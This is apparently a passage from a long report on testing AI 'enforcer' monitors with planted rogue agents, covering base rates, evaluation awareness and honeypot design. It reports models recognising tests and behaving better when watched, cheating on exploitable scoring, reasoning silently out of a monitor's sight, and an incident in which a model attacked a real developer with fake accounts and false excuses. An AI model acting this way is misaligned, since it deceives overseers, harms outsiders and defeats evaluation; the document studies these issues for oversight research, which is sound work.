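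*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people consistently used a stricter criterion when targets were rare, meaning they demanded more evidence before reporting one. Their sensitivity showed no consistent change. The shift in criterion was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them that most displays contained no target. The size of the shift may be exaggerated, since smaller studies found larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

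If an enforcer behaved like these searchers, a test full of rogues would overstate both its catch rate and its wrongful action rate. Reweighting the results to the real base rate, as in the comparison of A and B, wouldn't fix this, because it assumes that both rates stay the same when the base rate changes.

### False weapons in real luggage

Many airports deal with the rarity of real weapons by planting false ones. *Threat image projection* inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag as a screener looks at it. The screener is supposed to report the weapon and then learns it was false. The system makes weapons seem less rare, gives screeners practice and records the share of false weapons each one finds. At many airports, screeners with low scores must retrain.

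In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate the realism of 600 pictures containing false weapons. The pictures came from a European airport where screeners found 88% of the false weapons. The raters judged 34% of the pictures unrealistic, including 65% of those of loose items in trays but only 8% of those of bags. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no terrorist would do, like leaving a gun on top of a small purse.

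The researchers think the 88% probably overstates how many real weapons screeners would find, because unrealistic weapons should generally be easier to spot. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because people who find more false weapons also do better on a separate certification test. That distinction is reasonable and may also apply to enforcers, since a test could rank two enforcers correctly even if both scores were too high. But both the certification test and the projected images use planted weapons, so the agreement between them is only indirect evidence of how well screeners find real ones.

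The score also depends on which pictures are in the library. According to GAO's 2016 review of screener training, the TSA might replace a picture that screeners nearly always caught with a harder one, and check whether a picture they often missed was unrealistically difficult. Both practices are sensible for a training tool, but a change in the average score may then reflect a change in the pictures. Testers who want to compare an enforcer's scores over several years should keep some planted cases unchanged and secret.

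Frequent planting can also change the behaviour that testers are trying to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a rare letter T or O among similar shapes. In some sessions they added extra displays that always contained a target. When all the extra displays contained one letter, students got better at finding that letter in the ordinary displays but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen more often, which may explain the difference. An enforcer that remembers its past cases might similarly get better at catching only the kinds of rogue that testers plant. Its score would rise, but the provider would be no safer from other kinds.

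### Do AI systems show the same effect?

The human effect may not carry over to an AI enforcer, which doesn't get bored and, if it examines every agent in a fresh conversation, can't tell that the last thousand were innocent. But an enforcer may read many cases at once, keep a memory, or have instructions that mention how rare rogues are, and any of these could affect its criterion.

The closest experiment on AI concerns offensive text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed harmful sentences with harmless ones and asked three small language models to list the harmful ones. The harmful share ranged from 5% to 50%. Llama 3, whose results they describe in most detail, found a larger proportion of the harmful sentences when there were more of them. All three models found a smaller proportion as the text got longer. The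 models estimated the number of harmful sentences more accurately in mixed passages than when they judged sentences one at a time, but they still often picked the wrong ones.

The resemblance to the human effect may be superficial. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the best current models, and the passages were random collections of sentences. Harmful sentences were rare within one long text rather than over a long shift. The models may just have had trouble keeping track of a long list.

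Other work shows more directly that context can affect an AI's verdict. *Judged in Company* (2026) finds that when a language model judges several items together, its verdict on one depends on the others. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models decided whether a person or an AI had written a text. Adding a sentence about the frequency of AI texts moved the criterion by an average of 0.42 standard deviations, and reordering the possible answers moved it by 0.78. In the example above, a shift of 0.42 towards caution would double the share of missed rogues, from 7% to 14%. An enforcer's score could therefore depend on seemingly trivial details of its instructions, so testers should use exactly the instructions it will have on patrol.

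Testers can check for a rarity effect by putting the same planted rogues in two streams of cases, one where half the cases are rogue and one where perhaps one in a thousand is. This would be very slow with people, but with AI, testers could start 430 copies of the enforcer and give each a thousand cases containing a single rogue. If the copies catch a smaller share of the rogues than the enforcer does when half the cases are rogue, the score from that first stream overstates how well the enforcer would do on patrol.

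### Making the evidence stronger

Testers can rely less on their own imagination by basing planted cases on real incidents. Felicia and colleagues did this because genuine cases were too rare for statistics and the companies' logs were confidential. They separated each agent's legitimate task from the way it broke the rules, then had AI models write the transcripts. People with security experience reviewed every one. The finished transcripts are cleaner than real logs. The researchers defend this because it let them control exactly when and how each violation happened, but it is still a disadvantage for predicting what an enforcer would do in real use.

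Testers can also report scores by type and difficulty instead of as one average. Here is an invented example:

| Kind of rogue | Catch rate | Share of plants | Share of real rogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself quickly | 98% | 70% | 30% |
| Copies itself slowly | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Waits for weeks before acting | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| **Overall catch rate** | | **89%** | **69%** |

The enforcer behaves identically in both columns. The overall rate falls because fast copiers are easy to plant and make up most of the test. In practice, nobody knows the figures in the last column, but a provider with separate scores for each type can try different guesses. If rogues adapt, they will tend to shift towards the type in the bottom row, so the lowest score may be a better forecast than the average. However, each type needs enough plants of its own, because catching all 18 rogues of one type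 would still be compatible with a true catch rate of about 82%.

The best evidence would come from comparing the score with the enforcer's catch rate on real rogues found by other means, such as a customer disputing a bill or another company tracing an attack. Suppose such sources turn up 20 real rogues and the enforcer had already stopped 12 of them. The catch rate for these is 60%, with an interval of 39% to 78%. That interval is wide, but it doesn't overlap with the 86% to 98% from the planted cases, so 20 real cases can be enough to show that the plants were too easy.

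The way those 20 came to light can bias the sample. It will contain too many misses if victims complain only when a rogue has got past the enforcer, and too many easy catches if the outside sources notice only clumsy rogues.

The provider could avoid both problems by investigating a random sample of the agents that its enforcer left alone. But if one agent in 10,000 is a rogue, even a large sample might contain none, and the investigators' false alarms could outnumber the rogues they find. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) addresses the same problem for banned posts online. If *θ* is the true share of violations, *r* the share of them that a reviewer recognises and *f* the share of innocent items the reviewer wrongly flags, the measured share is *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*). With *θ* at one in 10,000, *r* at 90% and *f* at only 0.1%, the measured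 share is about 11 times too high. Nearly all the "missed rogues" would be innocent, so people would have to confirm each one before anyone blamed the enforcer. The provider can make the search more efficient by sampling suspicious-looking agents more heavily and giving each of them less weight in the estimate, but it would still find few of the rogues that don't look suspicious.

### What a sceptic can still object to

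Even with all these improvements, there is reason to doubt the score. Plants rebuilt from incidents resemble rogues that somebody noticed, and the most important rogues may be the ones nobody has noticed. Comparisons with rogues found by other means have the same problem, since no sample can include an agent that goes unnoticed by its victims, the enforcer and outside investigators. Past incidents also involve older models, and a more capable rogue might use methods that those models could not.

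There is no statistical answer to this, because a confidence interval applies only to cases like those in the test. A provider choosing between two enforcers may not need their exact catch rates, but rankings can change with the cases too. For example, the monitors that Felicia's team tested swapped places on false alarms in a different set of transcripts. A ranking is more convincing if the same enforcer does better on several sets that different people built independently.

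An enforcer's failures on planted cases are stronger evidence of how it would handle real rogues than its successes are. If it overlooks an agent that openly makes dozens of unauthorised copies, it will probably overlook real agents that do the same, and cleverer ones are unlikely to be easier to catch. This inference can fail, though, because planted cases are sometimes harder to find than real ones, as Andrews found with faults planted by hand. Before concluding that an enforcer is weak, testers should therefore check that the rogues it missed left evidence it could have found.

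## Can enforcers tell a planted case from a real one, and what follows?

Even a large and varied set of plants predicts an enforcer's behavior on patrol only if the enforcer treats planted rogues like real ones. An enforcer that suspects a test might investigate more carefully than usual, which would inflate its score. It might also use more force than usual because it thinks nobody real will get hurt.

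### How an enforcer could recognise a plant

Testers often leave accidental traces in the cases they make. In Anthropic's first auditing game, the name "Carlos Mendoza" led one team to the fake documents, and in the peer-preservation study some agents noticed that another model's "weights" were almost entirely zeros. At the cloud provider, a planted customer might have a week-old account and no helpdesk complaints. Some real customers have these traits too, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much more common the traits are among plants.

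Fixing such details may help less as models improve. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that larger models rely less on the format of a prompt and more on the situation it describes. A fake log could be perfectly formatted and still describe an event that is too convenient, such as a rogue agent finding an administrator's password just as the enforcer starts watching.

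An enforcer with a long-term memory may remember a scenario that testers reuse. Wiping its memory won't help if the scenario is in its training data, which could include a published paper, a leaked file or the logs of an earlier test. A model can also learn what tests are like in general. According to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's model Muse Spark named the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots".

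Safety precautions can affect the timing of planted cases in ways that help an enforcer tell them from real ones. Suppose testers release live replicators only during a 40-hour working week, when staff are there to stop them, while real rogues are equally likely to start at any of the week's 168 hours. All of the plants would then appear during working hours, but only about 24% of the real rogues would. An enforcer that detected this pattern could identify any rogue that appeared outside those hours as real.

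Training can also unintentionally teach an enforcer to recognise plants. Developers can reward right answers only where they know the ground truth, which mostly means on planted cases. If they also penalise the computing time that careful investigation uses, training will favour an enforcer that investigates carefully only when a case looks likely to be graded. Filtering the training data may not prevent this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a short training run in which the model's evaluation awareness rose even though the researchers had removed the examples that showed it.

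Choosing between versions of an enforcer can have the same effect. Suppose a developer tests 20 variants on 60 plants. Nineteen of them catch 90% of all rogues, planted or real. The other recognises plants and catches 98% of them, but only 80% of real rogues. It will come first or tie for first about 85% of the time, so the developer will probably pick the variant that is worst at catching real rogues. Retesting the winner on fresh plants corrects for luck but wouldn't expose this variant, because it would recognise those plants too.

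### Why a perfectly realistic plant is still probably a plant

Even if testers removed every clue, an enforcer could still work out that most of the rogues it meets are plants, because real ones are rare. If testers plant 100 rogues a month and one real rogue turns up in that time, an enforcer that assumes every rogue is a test will be right about 99% of the time.

The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

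odds that a rogue is planted = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the number of planted rogues for each real one, here 100 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the rogue is planted, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rogue is real.

| What the enforcer notices | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a plant | Chance of a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
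| A flaw found in half of plants and 1% of real rogues | 50 | 5,000 to 1 | 99.98% |
| Nothing that differs between plants and real rogues | 1 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| A detail ten times as common in real rogues | 0.1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| A detail 100 times as common in real rogues | 0.01 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Realism affects only the likelihood ratio. Even perfect realism, which makes the ratio 1, leaves the odds at 100 to 1 that a case is planted, so realism alone can't make an enforcer unsure whether a case is real. Testers could bring the odds to 1 to 1 by planting only one rogue a month, but planting 100 would then take more than eight years. An enforcer that caught all 12 in the first year might still have a true catch rate of only 78%.

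The 99% applies only once the enforcer knows that an agent is rogue. Suppose 10,000 of the provider's real customers run systems that resemble rogues, and testers plant 100 rogues and 100 innocent lookalikes. Only about 2% of these suspicious agents are plants, so the enforcer has little reason to suspect a test when it starts investigating an agent. It has a very good reason once it finds that nobody authorised the copying. The share of rogues that it detects may therefore be more trustworthy than the share of detected rogues that it stops.

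Whether the odds do any harm depends on the enforcer's goal. If the goal is to stop rogues, it should act anyway, since stopping a plant does almost no harm and sparing a real rogue could do a great deal. An enforcer that favours sparing rogues but aims for a good score should also act, because somebody is probably grading it. New York's police department defended its recognisable integrity tests in much the same way.

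An enforcer that can't tell plants from real rogues has to treat them alike, so its score would be accurate while testing continued. But an enforcer that behaves well because it expects a test might behave differently when a test is less likely, such as after the trial ends or in a data centre where nobody plants anything. It might also behave differently when it sees something testers couldn't have faked, such as an attack on a hospital that is already in the news.

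### Blind samples in a crime laboratory

People who handle many real cases can fail to notice even frequent tests. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, the quality division prepares drugs, blood, fingerprints and other evidence with known answers, then submits them to the center's analysts as ordinary police cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the division submitted 973 of these samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them and spotted 51 as tests, or about 6% of those completed.

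That is a low share, though analysts may have had suspicions they never reported. The laboratory had two advantages over anyone testing an enforcer. Its plants can be identical to real evidence, since a bag of cocaine is the same whoever sends it. It also receives many thousands of real requests a year, so an analyst who found cocaine in a sample had no reason to think the case was probably a test. People testing enforcers can expect a much higher share unless real rogues become common.

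### How often current models suspect a test

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI enforcers recognise planted cases. The available figures come from models that were test subjects, not enforcers, so applying them to enforcers is an inference.

The highest figure is 96%, for a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that is how often the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested, or that it could tell tests from real tasks. A model that considered the possibility during every task, including real ones, would score 100%.

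Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it measures something narrower. According to cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examine transcripts from its automated audit. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The 43% is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic's report gives little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because the direction of the effect determines whether a test score is too high or too low.

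An informal experiment from November 2026 provides some evidence about the direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, in a honeypot environment where it could cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the first line of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

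The result covers one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The line might also have worked as a reminder to behave, whether or not the model believed it. But other results in the same post support the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, a third as often as another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable scoring system, and peralice had the impression that the two models exploit weak scoring about equally often. If that is right, much of the improvement on honeypots didn't carry over to work that looked less like a trap.

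Testers can't rely on a model to mention its suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of all six models studied. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could therefore hold information about being in a test without writing it down. Newer models can also do more reasoning silently. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI research, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Suspecting that a case is planted takes far less reasoning than solving such problems.

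Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often models took covert actions. In other experiments it summarises, doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of models with public weights. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes research suggesting that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. That could explain both the disagreement and why the benchmark line affected Fable 5.2 so much more than Fable 5.1.

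A high rate of suspicion therefore doesn't show that an enforcer's score is wrong, but it can lead testers to abandon an assessment. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

### Careful only when someone is testing

Volkswagen deliberately built this failure into its cars. American regulators measured exhaust fumes by running a car on rollers in a laboratory at speeds set by a published schedule. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in its September 2015 notice of violation that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected these tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls properly during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the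 permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 482,000 cars in the United States had the software.

Each clue came from the test procedure. A car on rollers goes through a set pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel, which almost never happens on a road. The official test was precise and repeatable, so it was good for comparing cars but also easy to recognise. Repeating it would have produced the same reassuring result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the boots of three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, exceeded the limit, one by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times.

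Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that made its cars run cleaner during emissions tests, but an enforcer could come to perform better during tests through training or selection, without anyone intending it, and no line of code would reveal it. Suppose it stops 95% of rogues when it suspects a test and 60% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test with 96% of plants but only 5% of real rogues, its test score will be about 94%, but it will stop only about 62% of real rogues. If it suspected a test equally often with both, the score would be accurate, however often that was. Testers therefore need to know how often the enforcer suspects a test when there isn't one, which they can't measure by testing it.

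The same habit would make the measured wrongful action rate too low. An enforcer that reads a customer's contract only when it suspects a test would leave nearly all the planted lookalikes running, but would shut down similar systems belonging to real customers.

### Taking real targets for dummies

A model that thinks it is in a simulation may also behave worse than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may misbehave because it has detected that its actions will have no consequences. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* says that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent. This makes a model look worse than it is when the case is simulated, but it is dangerous when the model mistakes a real case for a simulation.

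This appears to have happened in AISI's cyber tests in July 2026. The models had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 122 runs by seven models, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

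In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods first and failed. It then concluded that the target network installed software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose a project there whose developer had no connection to the test. It submitted a malicious change, emailed the developer to urge approval and used fake accounts to add pressure. When a reviewer pointed out problems, it called them an "honest mistake", pretended to fix them and tried to put the malicious code back. It continued until it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The developer never approved the change, and AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted but still calls the incident serious.

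Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's detailed study of the incident, looked at whether it had good reason to. They asked the model whether the developer was real and compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument from the answers of the models they tested. These are four that Mythos 5 used:

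| Argument that the developer was simulated | Share of answers | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains instructions for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human programmers use such assistants |
| The exercise must be solvable | 34% | It assumes that attacking the developer is the intended solution |
| A real exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger | 17% | It makes the same assumption |
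| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

Every invalid argument the researchers saw favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would have allowed Mythos 5 to carry on. If the model were merely bad at weighing evidence, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

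A further experiment supports that explanation. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 statements indicating that the developer and the internet connection were real. They then let the model continue, this time in a simulation with no internet connection. Once about four statements had been added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it went on attacking in every run, even with all 16. When the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

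Mythos 5 attacked even when it could say that the developer was real, so the belief that the developer was fake can't fully explain the attack. Correcting an enforcer's beliefs about which cases are planted might not be enough to make it careful.

### Two readings of the newer models' restraint

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's three newer models in 1% or less. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to this improvement, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

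AISI has some evidence for its doubt. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. But this doesn't refute Anthropic, because better training could have made the newer models both more cautious and more alert to tests. The newer models mostly said they held back because the attack was harmful or out of scope, which are the right reasons. A well-behaved model would write this, but so would a model that thought examiners were reading. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would need runs in which the newer models didn't suspect a test, and those are getting harder to produce.

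GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, since another AI model was generating them. It might be less reckless with real targets than its 32% suggests. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, because the July incident showed that a model can just as readily call real people simulated.

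### What this would mean for an enforcer

Models also mistake real work for a simulation outside tests. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's real internal traffic. An enforcer that made this mistake at the same rate would take about 7,600 of the cloud provider's million agents for simulations.

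Testers can also cause a model to mistake a real case for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. An outside company had built the tests, and the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. An enforcer told that every rogue it meets today is a drill would be in the same position if one were real.

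Frequent planting gives an enforcer a better reason to think a case is planted than any Mythos 5 had. If 99% of the rogues it meets are plants, it can reasonably assume that the next one is too. The risk is that it will assume the same of every suspicious agent, including the lookalikes, most of which are real.

Suppose a suspect has a 20% chance of being an authorised system, and wrongly deleting a real customer's system carries a penalty of 50 points. The expected penalty for deleting it without checking is 10 points, so the enforcer should read the contract first, even if that takes time worth 1 point. If the enforcer mistakenly believes that 99% of such suspects are planted, and counts only harm to real customers, the expected penalty falls to 0.1 points and the contract no longer seems worth reading.

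People who review the enforcer's decisions might not notice the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's reasoning made the attack sound legitimate. A reviewer who knows that the provider plants 100 rogues a month might likewise accept a note in the log that the deleted system was "probably a test".

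## How can the tests stay informative, and who should run them?

Testers first need to know how often an enforcer recognises planted cases and whether recognising them changes its behaviour. If so, they can improve the plants or try to change the enforcer. They also need to prevent anyone who gains from a high score from controlling the test.

### Measuring recognition

One method is to ask the enforcer, after it has dealt with a case, for the probability that the case was planted. The question may itself make the enforcer suspicious, so testers should put it to a copy that handles no further cases.

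The difference between an enforcer's answers for planted and real cases matters more than their general level. An enforcer that says every case has a 70% chance of being planted is very suspicious but can't tell the two apart. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen plant gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen real case, and guessing scores 50%. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) used this measure with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 83%, and a human comparison group scored 92%. Newer models would probably do better.

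The cloud provider has few real rogues to put in such a comparison. If it compares planted rogues with ordinary customers, an enforcer that merely recognises rogues will seem to recognise plants. A fairer test would compare planted innocent lookalikes with real customers whose systems resemble rogues, because the provider has thousands of such customers. That test can expose clues in the fake accounts and logs, but not in how planted rogues behave.

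The enforcer may not answer honestly, so testers can also train a separate program, called a classifier, to tell plants from real cases. If it sorts 90% of new cases correctly, the plants contain at least one clue, and testers can look for it by checking what the classifier relies on, such as the age of an account. But the enforcer may not be using that clue. If the classifier does no better than chance, that doesn't prove much either, because the enforcer may detect things that the classifier can't.

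Davies (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, gives an example of such a clue. In a synthetic attack, the agent's reasoning may mention a "side task" that is missing from the instructions shown to the monitor. Apollo Research, which tests AI models and monitors, favours giving an agent a main task and a harmful side task because testers then know for certain what the correct verdict is. However, the side task can also reveal that the attack is synthetic.

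To learn whether recognition affects behaviour, testers can run the same planted cases with and without a statement that this is a test. The result is easy to misread. Recall the enforcer that stops 95% of rogues when it suspects a test and 60% when it doesn't, and that suspects a test with 96% of plants. The statement would raise its score only from 93.6% to 95%, although suspicion makes a difference of 35 percentage points. The general formula is:

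change in score = (1 − *s*) × *d*

where *s* is the share of plants that the enforcer already suspects and *d* is the difference that suspicion makes. A change of 1.4 points means a *d* of 35 if *s* is 96%, but only 14 if *s* is 90%. A small change is therefore reassuring only if testers know that most of the plants had aroused no suspicion.

Testers can also add evidence that a planted case is real, such as a message from an engineer on duty, and see whether the enforcer does worse. Some runs should include, as a control, a sentence that asks for care without mentioning a test, because any reminder might improve behaviour.

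### Making plants harder to recognise

Basing plants on real activity removes many of the surrounding clues that could give them away. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's auto mode, a monitor that allows or blocks a coding agent's next action. Apollo inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions, and Anthropic acted on its recommendations. Someone still has to write the inserted step, though, and it may not fit the rest of the session. The test also raised the question of how to label actions when users leave an agent running for days, since it isn't obvious which of its later actions they have authorised. Testers may have to discard cases they can't label with confidence.

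OpenAI replays records of work done with Codex, its coding assistant, to see how a new model would behave, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The cloud provider could replay old customer logs to its enforcer in the same way. But if the enforcer does something that isn't in the logs, such as questioning the customer, testers have to invent the reply.

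Retiring plants after use protects against an enforcer that remembers them or was trained on data that included them. Testers can check whether an enforcer has learned the old plants by comparing its results on them with its results on new plants that an unrelated enforcer catches equally often. If the enforcer catches 96% of the old plants and 84% of the new ones, it has probably learned the old ones. Replacing retired plants is expensive, and it doesn't help if the new ones come from the same template. Testers would still have to keep a few old plants to compare scores over the years, and use them rarely.

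Random timing stops an enforcer from learning the schedule, but a fixed quota would undo some of the benefit. If testers always planted exactly 100 rogues a month, an enforcer that had already met 100 could conclude that the next one was real. Testers can avoid this by giving every hour the same chance of a plant, about 14%, and letting the monthly total vary. Planting live replicators at three in the morning would require staff on duty. A provider that can't afford them might use only logs and scripted agents at night, but then any live replicator that appeared at night would have to be real. Random timing also doesn't change the odds that a rogue is a plant, which remain 100 to one.

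When developers pick the version of an enforcer that scores best on their planted rogue agents, its score is likely to be inflated. Testing it on a hidden set of plants, which developers never use to train the enforcer or to choose between versions, gives a fairer score. A different team should build this set with different tools, so that its plants don't share telltale signs with the developer's. If one version far outscores the others on the developer's plants but not on the hidden ones, it may have learned to recognise the developer's work. The set stays hidden only if its owners release few results, perhaps just a pass or a fail for each version.

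### Changing the enforcer instead

Developers could train the enforcer to act the same way whether or not it suspects a test. They might show it each case twice, once with a statement that this is a test and once without, and penalise any difference in its actions. This should remove crude reactions to the word "test". But the enforcer sees all of these cases in training, so it may learn to be consistent only when it thinks it is being trained. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute. The experts disagreed about whether models trained to be honest and transparent would remain so in real use, which is a closely related question.

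In an earlier experiment by Apollo and OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), training against covert actions cut their rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised tests more often, which may explain part of the fall. Taylor and colleagues cite this experiment as a case where models that game evaluations threaten an audit's validity.

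Researchers have also tried to suppress test recognition inside a model. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints (notes on the kind of data a program handles) to its code only when it classified its situation as a test. They shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with real use, and it behaved as it would in real use even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The researchers knew what to look for because they had trained the model to behave this way.

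Anthropic tried something similar on an ordinary model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it in 2025. According to the system card, suppressing the internal signals linked to recognising a test made the model misbehave more often in some scenarios. This suggests that its good behaviour in tests depended partly on recognising them. But changing a model's internal activity can also disturb its other abilities, so testers should compare the result with the effect of an equally large shift in a random direction. Taylor and colleagues consider methods that examine a model's internals promising but too immature to make up for the loss of other kinds of oversight.

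Suppression has another drawback for an enforcer, although nobody seems to have tested it. A rogue may forge logs or stage a scene to mislead its investigator. An enforcer would notice the forgery the same way it would notice a planted rogue, by spotting details that don't fit. Permanently dulling that ability could make the enforcer easier to fool, so it would be safer to use suppression only for measurement, on copies that are never deployed.

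### Should the enforcer know that tests happen?

The case for secrecy is that an enforcer that doesn't expect tests will suspect fewer of them and have less reason to dismiss a real customer as a dummy. But a capable model's training data probably describes such tests, and the model can infer that real rogues are rare, so it may suspect tests anyway. Secrecy would also require testers to evade or lie if the enforcer asked about tests, and an enforcer that had learned to expect lies might not believe a later message that an emergency was real.

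If the enforcer is openly told about the tests, its instructions can cover what to do when it suspects one. They could require it to treat every case as real but let it record its suspicion in a separate field. Staff who reviewed its decisions wouldn't see the field, and developers would neither reward nor penalise what it wrote there, because a penalty would teach it to stop recording its suspicions. Testers could then continuously measure how well it recognises tests, using real cases as well as planted ones.

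Such a rule may not be enough, since Mythos 5 sometimes kept attacking even when its notes told it not to. The provider should probably admit that tests happen but keep their timing, number and content secret. Airport screeners and police officers are tested in much the same way.

Being open about honeypots doesn't settle how far to trust the enforcer's behaviour in them. Experts disagree about whether honeypots provide meaningful evidence at all, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. Disclosure might strengthen the sceptics' case, since any model would then have a reason to behave well near an unguarded password. But if an enforcer misbehaved despite knowing about honeypots, that would be stronger evidence against it.

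### Who gains from a good score?

An enforcer's developers may train it with a reward for each catch, or its vendor may charge by the catch. Either arrangement rewards waiting, because a rogue left alone makes more copies to catch. An enforcer could get even more catches by starting rogues itself or by provoking innocent agents into breaking their limits. People have exploited such bounties. In 1902, the French colonial government in Hanoi paid residents for rats' tails, and some cut off the tails and let the rats go, or bred rats for the money.

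No enforcer is known to have done this, but training can push models towards whatever their grader rewards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured a grader's preferences over users' instructions during training.

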